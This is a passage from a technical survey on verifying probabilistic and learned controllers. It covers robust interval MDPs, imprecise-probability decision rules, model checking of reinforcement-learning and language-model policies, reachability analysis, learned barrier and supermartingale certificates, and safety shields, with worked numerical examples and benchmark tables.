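The policy "a, then b" therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.7905 if the true probabilities lie within their intervals. If the probabilities instead take the values most favorable to the robot, the minimum in the equation becomes a maximum, and the optimistic value is 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215.

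The best policy here is the same as before, but bounds can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot with the parcel could also use an action d, which delivers it with a probability between 0.92 and 0.99. A controller that used midpoints would choose d, because its midpoint is 0.955 and b's is 0.95. A robust controller would choose b, because its delivery probability is at least 0.93, while d's could be as low as 0.92.

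### Finding the worst distribution

When an action has only two outcomes, nature simply makes the bad one as likely as its bounds allow. With more outcomes the probabilities must still sum to 1, so nature has to decide where to spend a limited amount of probability. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of the field, give the standard algorithm. Consider an action with three possible next states:

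| Value of next state | Permitted probability | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

1. Give every state its lower bound. These add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute.
2. Raise the state with the lowest value to its upper bound. This uses 0.2.
3. Move to the next lowest value and continue until nothing is left. The middle state receives the remaining 0.1.

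The action's worst-case value is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55. Starting from the highest value instead gives the best case, 0.75.

Robust value iteration solves this small problem for every action in every round. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) measured the extra running time on randomly generated MDPs with ten actions. The sets were based on relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With 500 states, ordinary value iteration took about 4.7 seconds and the robust version 8.8. With 2,000 states, the times were 136 and 650 seconds. Both versions needed roughly the same number of rounds.

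PRISM and Storm can both check interval MDPs. Intervals are also useful in abstraction. If an action succeeds with probability 0.86 in one state and 0.94 in another, a tool that merges the two states can give the action the interval from 0.86 to 0.94. The same idea can produce finite models of systems with continuous states, including those controlled by a neural network.

### Why the uncertainties must be independent

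The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for every state-action pair. This assumes that the transition probabilities chosen for one pair do not restrict those chosen for any other. An uncertainty set with this property is called rectangular, or more precisely (s, a)-rectangular, because it is the product of separate sets P(s, a).

Suppose the uncertainty comes from a wind of strength w, between 0 and 1, that pushes the robot towards c and away from g. Let a succeed with probability 0.85 + 0.1w and b with probability 0.97 − 0.04w. Each action alone has the same interval as before. But a is least likely to succeed when w = 0 and b when w = 1, so the two minimums can't occur together. The true minimum for "a, then b" is 0.85 × 0.97 = 0.8245, at w = 0. The robust Bellman equation gives 0.7905. That guarantee is sound but lower than necessary, because the rectangular set over-approximates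 the possible probabilities.

Iyengar uses the urn to show how much rectangularity can distort a probability. Someone draws a ball and first reveals only whether it is green. If β is the chance of blue, the ball is not green with probability 1/3 + β, and it is then red with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + β). The product, which is the overall chance of red, is 1/3 whatever β is. A rectangular model allows a different β at each stage. With β = 0 at the first stage and β = 2/3 at the second, the chance of red is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. With the values swapped it is 1, so the model gives a range from 1/9 to 1 for a probability known to be exactly 1/3.

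Giving up rectangularity makes the problem harder. Suilen and colleagues summarise the position for discounted rewards (rewards that count for less the later they arrive) and convex sets, following results of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem:

| Where nature's choices may be linked | Policies that are sufficient | Evaluating a given policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Memoryless, deterministic | Polynomial time |
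| Between actions in the same state | Memoryless, may need to randomise | Polynomial time |
| Between different states | May need memory and randomisation | NP-hard |

Randomisation can help in the middle case, as with a robot facing two doors. The left door opens with probability x and the right one with probability 1 − x, where x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the robot always picks the same door, the guaranteed probability that it opens is only 0.1. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose, the probability is 0.5 for every x, provided that x does not depend on the result of the toss.

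As far as anyone knows, even the fully rectangular case is harder than an ordinary MDP. Suilen and Pérez study sets of probabilities described by linear inequalities, which include intervals, in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026). They show that evaluating one memoryless policy takes polynomial time, and that deciding whether some policy guarantees a given discounted reward is in NP. If constraints can link the probabilities of different actions in the same state, the decision problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

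They also show that this problem is at least as hard as solving parity games, two-player games on graphs for which researchers have long sought a polynomial-time algorithm without finding one. The method can still be practical, because policy iteration, which alternately evaluates and improves a policy, runs in polynomial time on fully rectangular sets if the discount factor is fixed.

Rectangularity also raises the question of whether the transition distribution can change between visits to the same state. Iyengar contrasts two networks with uncertain delays. In a road network, traffic may have changed by the time a car returns to a junction, but in a fast data network, a packet may return while conditions are still the same. The distinction makes no difference for fully rectangular sets and memoryless policies, because a distribution that is worst at one visit is worst at every visit.

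### Temporal logic with uncertain probabilities

Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2012), in *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the method to any LTL formula. They form the usual product with an automaton, convert it into a form that shortest-path algorithms can handle, and apply robust dynamic programming. This produces a policy whose worst-case probability of satisfying the formula is within a chosen ε of the best possible. The running time is on the order of log(1/ε) times that of the same calculation with known probabilities.

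Combining the model with an automaton can itself introduce false independence. Consider a coin that lands heads with a fixed but unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, and the formula "heads first, then tails". The true probability is p(1 − p), which is never below 0.24. But the automaton is in a different state at each toss, so the product contains two copies of the same coin. If the algorithm treats these copies as independent, the worst case is p = 0.4 for the first toss and p = 0.6 for the second, which lowers the guaranteed probability to 0.16.

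Bounds of exactly 0 or 1 cause a different problem. Suppose a succeeds with a probability between 0.95 and 1, and the robot must visit c infinitely often. The robot's probability of success is 0 if each round carries any fixed chance of a crash, as in the original example, and 1 if there is no chance of a crash. Narrowing the interval does not help as long as it includes 1 and some smaller number. Many algorithms therefore require each transition to be either possible under every distribution in the set or impossible under all of them.

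### Learning the intervals from data

Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval for a probability estimated from trials. If an action succeeds with probability p, then after n independent trials the observed frequency differs from p by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 0.01, for 99 per cent confidence, gives n = ln(200)/(2ε²).

The robot's interval for a has ε = 0.05 and needs about 1,060 trials, and the interval for b has ε = 0.02 and needs about 6,620. If the observed frequencies are 0.9 and 0.95, the trials produce the intervals used above. Each interval has a 1 per cent chance of missing the true value, so both are correct with at least 98 per cent confidence, and the guarantee of 0.7905 holds with the same confidence.

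The number of trials needed grows more slowly with confidence than with precision. Raising the confidence for one interval from 99 to 99.999 per cent multiplies the number of trials by 2.3, while halving the interval's width multiplies it by four. The higher confidence is useful when a model has a thousand intervals that must all be correct.

Long missions require very precise estimates of per-step probabilities. Suppose a system survives each step with a probability between 0.999 and 0.9999, an interval less than a thousandth wide. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is then between 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. Rectangularity doesn't cause this spread, because a survival rate that stays the same at every step can produce either figure. Obtaining an interval this narrow for the per-step probability would take about 13 million trials with Hoeffding's inequality, although inequalities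 designed for rare events need fewer.

When an action has many outcomes, a separate interval for each probability is often a poor summary of the data. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that such intervals can lead to very conservative policies. They instead keep every distribution under which the observed data would not have been too unlikely. This excludes combinations where several estimates are all wrong by the maximum amount, which separate intervals allow. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem likewise use past transitions to build one region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, then look for the policy with the best worst case over that region.

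### Sampling whole models

Some uncertain quantities follow a distribution. A drone's chance of a safe flight depends on the weather, and records of past weather show how often each kind of day occurs. A robust analysis is based on the worst day the model allows, regardless of how often such days occur. Thom Badings and co-authors instead use the scenario approach, which gives a guarantee for a random day. As Suilen and colleagues describe it, the engineer samples days, builds the MDP for each and computes its probability of a safe flight. Statistical theory then bounds how often a new day will be worse than the samples.

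In the simplest version, the engineer draws N independent days and takes the lowest success probability among them, say 0.81. If more than a fraction ε of all days had a lower probability, the chance of drawing none of those days would be less than (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.01 and N = 459, this bound is just under 0.01. So with 99 per cent confidence, a safe flight has probability at least 0.81 on at least 99 per cent of days.

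This method needs samples from the distribution but no formula for it, and the number of samples does not depend on how many states the MDP has. It also handles links between states easily, because each sample is a complete and consistent model. But it gives no guarantee for the remaining 1 per cent of days.

The calculation also assumes that the drone's controller can see the day's weather and choose the best policy for it. If the engineer instead uses the samples to choose one policy for every day, the samples are no longer an independent test of that policy, and the bound has to account for this.

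### How much caution costs

The usual complaint about robust methods is that they are too pessimistic. If a task requires ten different actions all to succeed, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, the guaranteed probability of success is 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20, compared with 0.35 at the midpoints. The ten estimates are very unlikely all to be too high by the full margin if their errors are independent, but this could happen if the errors share a cause, such as a badly calibrated sensor.

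Iyengar compared robust and ordinary policies in simulated problems where the decision maker must choose when to stop a process and collect a reward. With uncertainty sets at the 95 per cent confidence level, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary one when the estimated probabilities were correct, but its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as high. The two policies differed in only a few states, which suggests that the robust policy was cautious mainly where errors would do the most damage. These experiments were preliminary, and the ratio will vary from problem to problem.

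The choice of set is a more serious difficulty, because the guarantee covers only the probabilities inside it. If the interval runs from 0.85 to 0.95, the guarantee does not cover a true probability of 0.84. Trials on a dry floor can produce a narrow interval with high confidence, but they do not bound the probability on a wet floor. Widening the interval to be safe weakens the guarantee, and the mathematics does not determine how wide it should be. A robust proof is still easier to criticise than one based on single numbers, because the amount of error it can tolerate is explicit.

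### Competing decision rules

With a single distribution, the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected values, and there are several rules for choosing among the options. Suppose an event has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Option A is worth 1 if the event happens, option B is worth 1 if it does not, and option C is worth 0.4 either way.

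- Maximin, the rule in the robust Bellman equation, compares the worst cases. These are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so it chooses C.
- Isaac Levi's E-admissibility keeps the options that are best under at least one distribution in the set. A or B always pays at least 0.5 on average, so C is never best, and the rule keeps only A and B.
- Walley's maximality rejects an option only if one other option beats it under every distribution. Neither A nor B does that to C, so all three survive.

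If a coin toss between A and B is allowed, it ranks above C under maximin because it is worth 0.5 whatever the probability is. C is also no longer acceptable under maximality.

This disagreement matters more for choosing a policy than for verifying one. To verify that a given policy succeeds with probability at least 0.79, an engineer needs only the lower bound. The proof does not show whether the engineer should choose a policy by its lower bound.

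### Dilation and infra-Bayesianism

With a credal set, new evidence can also widen the bounds on a probability, whichever way the evidence turns out. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, known as dilation, in 1993. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and an unrelated statement S is true with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A friend who knows whether S is true looks at the coin and says "same" if "heads" and S are both true or both false, and "different" otherwise. Before the report, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2. After "same", the coin shows heads exactly when S is true, so the probability of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.9. After "different", it shows heads exactly when S is false, which gives the same range.

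Dilation can make a maximin agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 on heads. Before the report, the probability of heads is 0.5, so buying the ticket has an expected profit of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. After either report, the lowest possible probability of heads is 0.1, so the worst-case expected profit is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 and the agent refuses to buy. The agent would therefore pay a small sum beforehand not to hear the report.

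Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have developed since 2020, includes a way of updating that avoids such reversals. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses describes the whole environment correctly, but the real world is far more complicated than any agent inside it can represent. Infra-Bayesianism therefore allows partial hypotheses. For example, the hypothesis "every second digit in this sequence is 0" leaves the other digits unspecified and corresponds to the set of all distributions that obey the rule. The agent weights its hypotheses with a prior, as a Bayesian does, but scores a policy on each hypothesis by how it performs under the worst distribution in that hypothesis's set. This makes it less cautious than an agent that takes the worst case over all its hypotheses together.

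To update on evidence, the agent keeps a set of pairs, each made up of a distribution that need not sum to 1 and the expected utility from the events that did not happen. In the example, let q be the probability of S. Suppose the agent has planned to buy the ticket after either report, and it then hears "same".

- If it buys, this branch contributes 0.5(q − 0.4) to its expected profit and the other branch contributes 0.5(0.6 − q). The total is 0.1 for every q.
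- If it refuses, only the other branch contributes. Its worst value, at q = 0.9, is −0.15.

The agent therefore buys, as it had planned. Changes in q affect the two branches in opposite directions, and the extra number retains this information after the report.

In exchange, the agent's beliefs after an update depend on what it wanted and what it would have done in situations it now knows are not real, so an infra-Bayesian can't separate beliefs from goals as fully as a Bayesian can. The theory is also much further from use than interval MDPs. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies how quickly an agent that doesn't know which set is right can learn to do almost as well as that set guarantees. It doesn't address whether a computer could do this learning efficiently.

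### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians object that an interval omits how plausible the values inside it are. After 954 successes in 1,060 trials of *a*, values near 0.9 are far more plausible than values near 0.85. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over each unknown probability, and sees *b* succeed in 95 per cent of its trials, would put the robot's chance of success at about 0.854. The same calculation gives less than one chance in a million that the true figure is below 0.7905. Part of this contrast arises because the interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded quantity and is loose for this one. An exact confidence interval for *a*, which also needs no prior, would be about half as wide.

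They also argue that imprecise agents can miss guaranteed profits. Adam Elga gave an example with two bets in 2010. One loses 10 if a statement is true and wins 15 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. Together they win 5 whatever happens. If an agent's probability for the statement ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the bets' worst-case expected values are −5 and −7.5, so an agent that judges each bet separately by maximin refuses both. Defenders of credal sets can reply that the agent should evaluate the whole sequence of choices, as infra-Bayesian agents do. That works in this example, but the agent can then no longer judge a bet without considering which others it will be offered.

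The main difficulty with a Bayesian approach is obtaining the prior. Nilim and El Ghaoui object that applying it to an uncertain MDP requires a complete prior over the transition probabilities, which is rarely available in practice. Reasonable priors give nearly the same answer when there are thousands of trials and both outcomes are common, but they may not when failures are rare, and safety cases often depend on rare failures.

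Suppose a system has run for 1,000 steps without a failure, and an engineer wants the probability that it will survive another 1,000. A uniform prior over the failure rate gives 1001/2001, or about 0.50. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when there is no prior information, gives about 0.71. The data do not favour either prior strongly enough to decide between them, so an engineer with no other reason to prefer one can keep both and report a range from 0.50 to 0.71, which is again a credal set.

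## Verifying a learned policy inside a model of its environment

In the last two sections, the algorithm that computed a probability also chose the policy. Many controllers are instead neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to earn more. This training doesn't guarantee safety, since a policy can earn a high average reward and still crash occasionally. To get a guarantee, an engineer has to analyse the trained network together with a model of its environment.

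### Querying the policy in every state

If the environment is an MDP with finitely many states, the verifier can run the network on each state that the policy can reach. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this for policies that choose their actions at random:

1. Run the network on the initial state to obtain π(a | s), the probability of each action.
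2. Add every state to which an action with positive probability can lead, and run the network on those too. Repeat until no new states appear.
3. Combine the policy's probabilities with the environment's: P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summed over the actions.
4. Give the resulting Markov chain, called the induced chain, to the model checker Storm.

Suppose a network controls the delivery robot from the earlier examples, and at s it chooses a with probability 0.76 and b with probability 0.24. The robot then moves from s to c with probability 0.76 × 0.9 = 0.684, to g with probability 0.24 × 0.95 = 0.228, and to the crash state with probability 0.088. It always returns from c to s, so its overall chance of crashing is 0.088/(1 − 0.684), or about 0.28.

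An earlier tool, COOL-MC, reduced computation by following only the most likely action in each state. For this robot, that means always choosing action a, which gives a crash probability of 1 instead of 0.28. Gross and Spieker compared this shortcut with the full chain on policies trained for three simple games.

| Game and event | States in full chain | Probability, full chain | Probability, likeliest actions only | Seconds, full chain |
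|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 496 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 11 |
| Freeway: turns back to the start | 272 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Crazy Climber: hit by an object | 40,960 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1,313 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 15,625 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1,325 |

The shortcut's result for Crazy Climber was that the player is never hit, but under the actual policy the player is hit with probability 1. A likely reason is that the property has no time limit. A policy that gives even a tiny probability to a dangerous move will make that move if the game goes on long enough, just as the robot that always chose action a eventually crashed. Limiting the number of steps, as in Avoidance, would better measure how dangerous the policy is.

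This method treats the policy as a black box, regardless of the network's size. The queries amount to a proof because they cover every state the policy can reach, just as Bak and Tran's queries cover every rounded input. The method requires a policy that depends only on the current state, and an environment model with discrete states and actions and known probabilities.

### Language models as policies

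In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) apply the same method to language models. An encoder turns each state into a written prompt, and a parser turns the language model's reply into an action. If the reply names no valid action, the parser can substitute a default. The proof therefore covers the encoder, language model and parser together. Rewording the prompt creates a new policy, which requires a new proof.

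The table gives the probability of failure for five small open models on three tasks, with the number of reachable states in brackets. The last row is for a conventional policy trained by reinforcement learning. In Taxi, a car must not run out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes, and each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. In Stock Market, a trader must not go bankrupt.

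| Policy | Taxi | Frozen Lake | Stock Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Trained policy | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake shows why the choice of property matters. The property did not require reaching the goal. Mistral's policy can reach only four squares, and the shortest path to the goal covers seven, so it avoids the water by never crossing the lake. DeepSeek-R1's score on Taxi is also less impressive than it looks, because two of its replies on the six reachable states were invalid.

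Generating replies took almost all the running time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took an average of 15 minutes per state on Frozen Lake. Even at one second per state, a model with a million states would take more than 11 days.

The method also requires the model to give the same reply every time it receives the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues ensured by fixing the random seed. A deployed language model usually samples its replies, and the Crazy Climber example shows that an analysis assuming one fixed action per state can be badly wrong about a policy that samples. An exact analysis would need the probability of every reply, which the software Gross and colleagues used to run the models did not expose. The method does not cover an agent that remembers its conversation unless each possible history is treated as a separate state. With ten possible observations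 per step, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps.

### Dividing a continuous state space into regions

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so no finite number of queries can cover every state. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into regions and bound the policy's action probabilities over each region. Their method needs white-box access because it computes these bounds from a mixed-integer encoding of the network's weights.

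The networks score each action and convert the scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives action j the probability e^(zⱼ)/Σ e^(zᵢ). Consider a policy that chooses between braking and accelerating, and suppose that throughout a region the score for braking lies between 1 and 2 and the score for accelerating lies between 0 and 0.5. The probability of braking is highest when braking scores 2 and accelerating scores 0, which gives e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. It is lowest when the scores are 1 and 0.5, which gives about 0.62. The policy therefore brakes with a probability between 0.62 and 0.88 everywhere in the region.

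If this interval is too wide to be useful, the tool splits the region. It samples 1,000 states, makes the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones, and repeats until every interval is narrower than a chosen threshold. It then computes the region each action leads to from each piece. The result is an interval MDP whose intervals come from the policy. The environment is deterministic in this model.

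An abstract state may consist of several pieces, any of which could contain the true state. The verifier therefore takes the worst case over the pieces as well as over the probabilities inside the intervals. Bacci and Parker prove that the resulting probability of failure within k steps is never below the true one. This is only an upper bound, so a policy with a bound of 3 per cent may in fact never fail.

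The tested networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. For most systems, the number of steps shown is the most the tool could check in three hours. "Merged" means the tool treats a region as already explored if it lies inside an earlier one.

| System | Steps | Regions | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, large starting range | 20 | Rectangles, merged | 0.63 | 30 |
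| | 20 | Octagons, merged | 0 | 33 |
| | 20 | Rectangles, not merged | 0.006 | 91 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles, merged, wide intervals | 0.62 | 29 |
| | 7 | Octagons, not merged, narrower intervals | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles, merged | 0.057 | 71 |

All three bouncing-ball results are for the same policy, whose true probability of failing within 20 steps is 0. The bound of 0.63 is therefore above 0 only because the regions are coarse.

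### Following the set of reachable states

When both the policy and the environment are deterministic, the verifier can drop the probabilities and track a single set of possible states. It starts with all permitted initial states. At each control step, it bounds the network's possible outputs and computes which states the system could reach under them. The system is safe up to a given time if none of the sets computed up to then overlaps the unsafe region.

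Each step starts from an enclosure that is already too large. In a simple example, the system's state is a single number x that starts between −1 and 1, and a network computes N(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals x. The next state is x − 0.5N(x), so the true state halves at every step.

- **Intervals.** If x lies between −r and r, then 0.5N(x) lies between −r/2 and r/2. Interval arithmetic forgets that both depend on the same x, so it puts the next state between −1.5r and 1.5r.
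- **Zonotopes.** A zonotope keeps the link with x, but it encloses each ReLU in a band. The two bands together add an error of up to r/4 to the next state, which therefore lies between −0.75r and 0.75r.

| Steps | True bound on the size of x | Zonotope | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 57.7 |

The interval analysis makes a stable system look unstable. The zonotope analysis proves that x shrinks, but its bound on x is more than 50 times too large after ten steps. Splitting the initial set at zero removes the error, but the number of pieces needed can grow rapidly with the number of dimensions.

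Physical systems add another source of error because the tool must also enclose the solutions of the equations of motion between control steps. A common method is the Taylor model, a polynomial approximation with an interval that bounds its error.

ARCH-COMP, the annual friendly competition for which Sasaki and colleagues reported the cruise control benchmark, shows what this approach can do. Its 2026 category for neural network controllers had four participating tools and 12 benchmarks, comprising 23 instances. The organisers do not rank the tools.

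| Tool | Instances reported | Proofs | Violations | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The immrax row follows the tool's results table, which lists rigid-body attitude control as violated, although the accompanying text describes it as verified.

All four tools proved the cruise control property, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. Two benchmarks remain open in their full form. In the first, CartPole, a cart balances a pole and the network acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten seconds of the specification. CORA proved the property for a starting range reduced to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3 per cent of the original volume. In the second, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, the speed limit depends on the distance to the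 target. Simulations looked stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach proved safety for half the original range of initial velocities.

How a controller is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. In one navigation benchmark, a robot must pass an obstacle and reach a goal. The benchmark's designers trained one controller in the ordinary way and another on whole sets of states at a time. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

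Verification results also depend on details of the model. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds, but immrax, which models the controller as reacting continuously, found a violation. In a benchmark on avoiding another aircraft, the specification covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools fixed one rule for choosing it. Their proofs hold only for that rule, while the violations they found refute the full specification because the pilot is allowed to follow that rule.

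The set of solved instances has hardly changed since 2025. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, making them far smaller than the largest networks that tools can analyse in isolation.

### Certificates that replace the step-by-step analysis

A certificate can guarantee a property for unlimited time even though checking it only involves single steps. One example is a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state. B must be at most 0 in every initial state and above 0 in every unsafe state, and any step from a state where B is at most 0 must lead to another such state. The system then never reaches an unsafe state, because B starts at or below 0 and no step can make it positive.

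For the halving system, suppose that states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe, and let B(x) = |x| − 1.5. B is negative in the initial states, which all have |x| ≤ 1, and positive in the unsafe states. The proof also requires that a state with |x| ≤ 1.5 stays in that range after one step. It does, because the zonotope analysis bounds the size of the next state by 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state, and one step of the analysis is enough to prove this, even though the analysis lost accuracy over ten steps.

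A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step that starts away from the target. For the halving system, V(x) = x² works because each step divides it by four. For continuous functions on a closed and bounded region that the system cannot leave, these conditions imply that the state converges to the target.

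When the environment is random, no useful function may decrease on every run, so the certificate has to decrease on average. Đorđe Žikelić and co-authors introduced a certificate of this kind, the reach-avoid supermartingale, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022). To prove that a system reaches its target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p, they look for a function V with these properties:

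- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

The probability bound holds because V starts at 1 or less and falls on average. If we stop the system when it reaches the target or when V reaches L = 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V at that point is at most 1. V is never negative, and it is at least L on the runs that stop because it reached L, so L times the probability of those runs is at most 1. Their probability is therefore at most 1/L = 1 − p. A run cannot enter an unsafe state without V reaching L, so the probability of entering one before reaching the target is also at most 1 − p.

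The system also can't run forever. Every step lowers the expected value of V by at least ε, and V can't go below zero, so the expected number of steps before stopping is at most 1/ε. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least p.

Suppose a robot stands at position 1 in a corridor, with the target at position 0 and a hole at position 4. At each step, its policy moves it one position towards the target with probability 0.8 and one position away with probability 0.2. A valid certificate is V(x) = 3ˣ/3.

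| Position | V | Expected V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (target) | 0.33 | – |
| 1 (start) | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 4 (hole) | 27 | – |

V decreases on average at positions 1, 2 and 3, and it is 27 at the hole, so the robot falls in with probability at most 1/27, or 3.7 per cent. The true probability is 3/255, about 1.2 per cent. Any function that passes the checks gives a sound bound, though a better certificate would give a tighter one.

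### Learning the certificate

Finding such a function by hand is hard when the policy is a network and the state has several dimensions. Žikelić and co-authors represent V by a second network and train it together with the policy, in a loop:

1. The learner adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a finite set of sample states.
2. The checker tests the conditions over the whole state space.
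3. If the checker finds states where a condition may fail, the learner adds them to its samples and trains again. If it finds none, V is a proof.

The checker evaluates the condition at finitely many grid points and extends the result to all states using a Lipschitz constant K, which bounds how fast the quantities involved can change from one state to another. If V decreases on average by more than Kτ at a grid point, it also decreases on average at every state within distance τ of that point.

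This step limits the size of the systems the method can handle. If K is 20 and V decreases by a little over 0.1 at each grid point, τ can be at most 0.005, so a state variable with a range of 10 needs about 1,000 grid points. With four such variables, the grid has at least 10¹² points. Other checkers use the bound propagation or constraint solving described in earlier sections. Two benchmarks in the 2026 neural network verification competition, Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, consist of such certificate conditions.

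As with the certificates from branch and bound, only the checker has to be correct. If the loop fails to find a certificate, that proves nothing, because the policy may be unsafe, the network for V may be too small, or training may have gone badly.

For longer tasks, *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) divides the specification into reach-avoid subtasks and learns a policy and a certificate for each. If one certificate guarantees that a robot collects a parcel with probability at least 0.9, and another guarantees that it delivers the parcel with probability at least 0.95 from any state where the first policy can finish, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.855.

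Learned certificates are also useful for systems that contain no neural network. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Mirco Giacobbe and co-authors verify LTL properties of hardware designs. They combine the design with an automaton that accepts the runs that violate the property. The automaton accepts a run by visiting certain states infinitely often. They train a network on random runs to output a number that never rises and falls at every visit to one of those states. The number has a lower limit and falls by at least a fixed amount each time, so infinitely many visits are impossible. A solver checks these conditions for every possible step of the hardware.

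### Shields

The methods so far verify a fixed policy, and a policy that fails verification needs repair or retraining. A shield instead replaces a policy's dangerous actions as the system runs, before they reach the environment. It works with any policy, including one that is still learning. To build it, an engineer needs a model of the parts of the environment that affect safety.

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a state where disaster can no longer be avoided. In most random environments every action carries some risk, so a practical shield has to allow some. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses model checking to compute, for each state and action, the lowest achievable probability of a later disaster. A fixed limit on this probability could leave some states with no permitted action, so the shield compares each action with the safest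 one available. It allows an action if δ times the action's risk is no greater than the lowest risk in that state, where δ is a parameter between 0 and 1.

This rule does not limit the total risk, as Heck, Macák and colleagues point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026). One of their examples can be read as a robot that passes two junctions and then a final stretch where it crashes with probability 0.1 whatever it does. At each junction it can take a safe road or a shortcut that adds a separate 0.1 probability of a crash. The total risk is 0.1 with no shortcuts, 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 with one, and 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 with two.

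If the limit is 0.2, the shield should allow one shortcut but not both. No value of δ achieves this. The shortcut has a risk of 0.19 and the safe road has a risk of 0.1 at each junction, so the shield treats the two junctions alike. With δ = 0.5 it allows both shortcuts, and with δ = 0.6 it blocks both. A correct shield has to keep track of what the robot did at the first junction.

Even with memory, no shield can be both safe and fully permissive in every MDP. Suppose chance sends the robot left or right with equal probability, a reckless action on either side leads to certain disaster, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 0.5. A policy that is reckless on only one side is acceptable, but a policy that is reckless on both is not. When the robot is on the left and attempts the reckless action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. If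 the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the left. If it allows the action, it must block the reckless action on the right, which interferes with the policy that is reckless only there.

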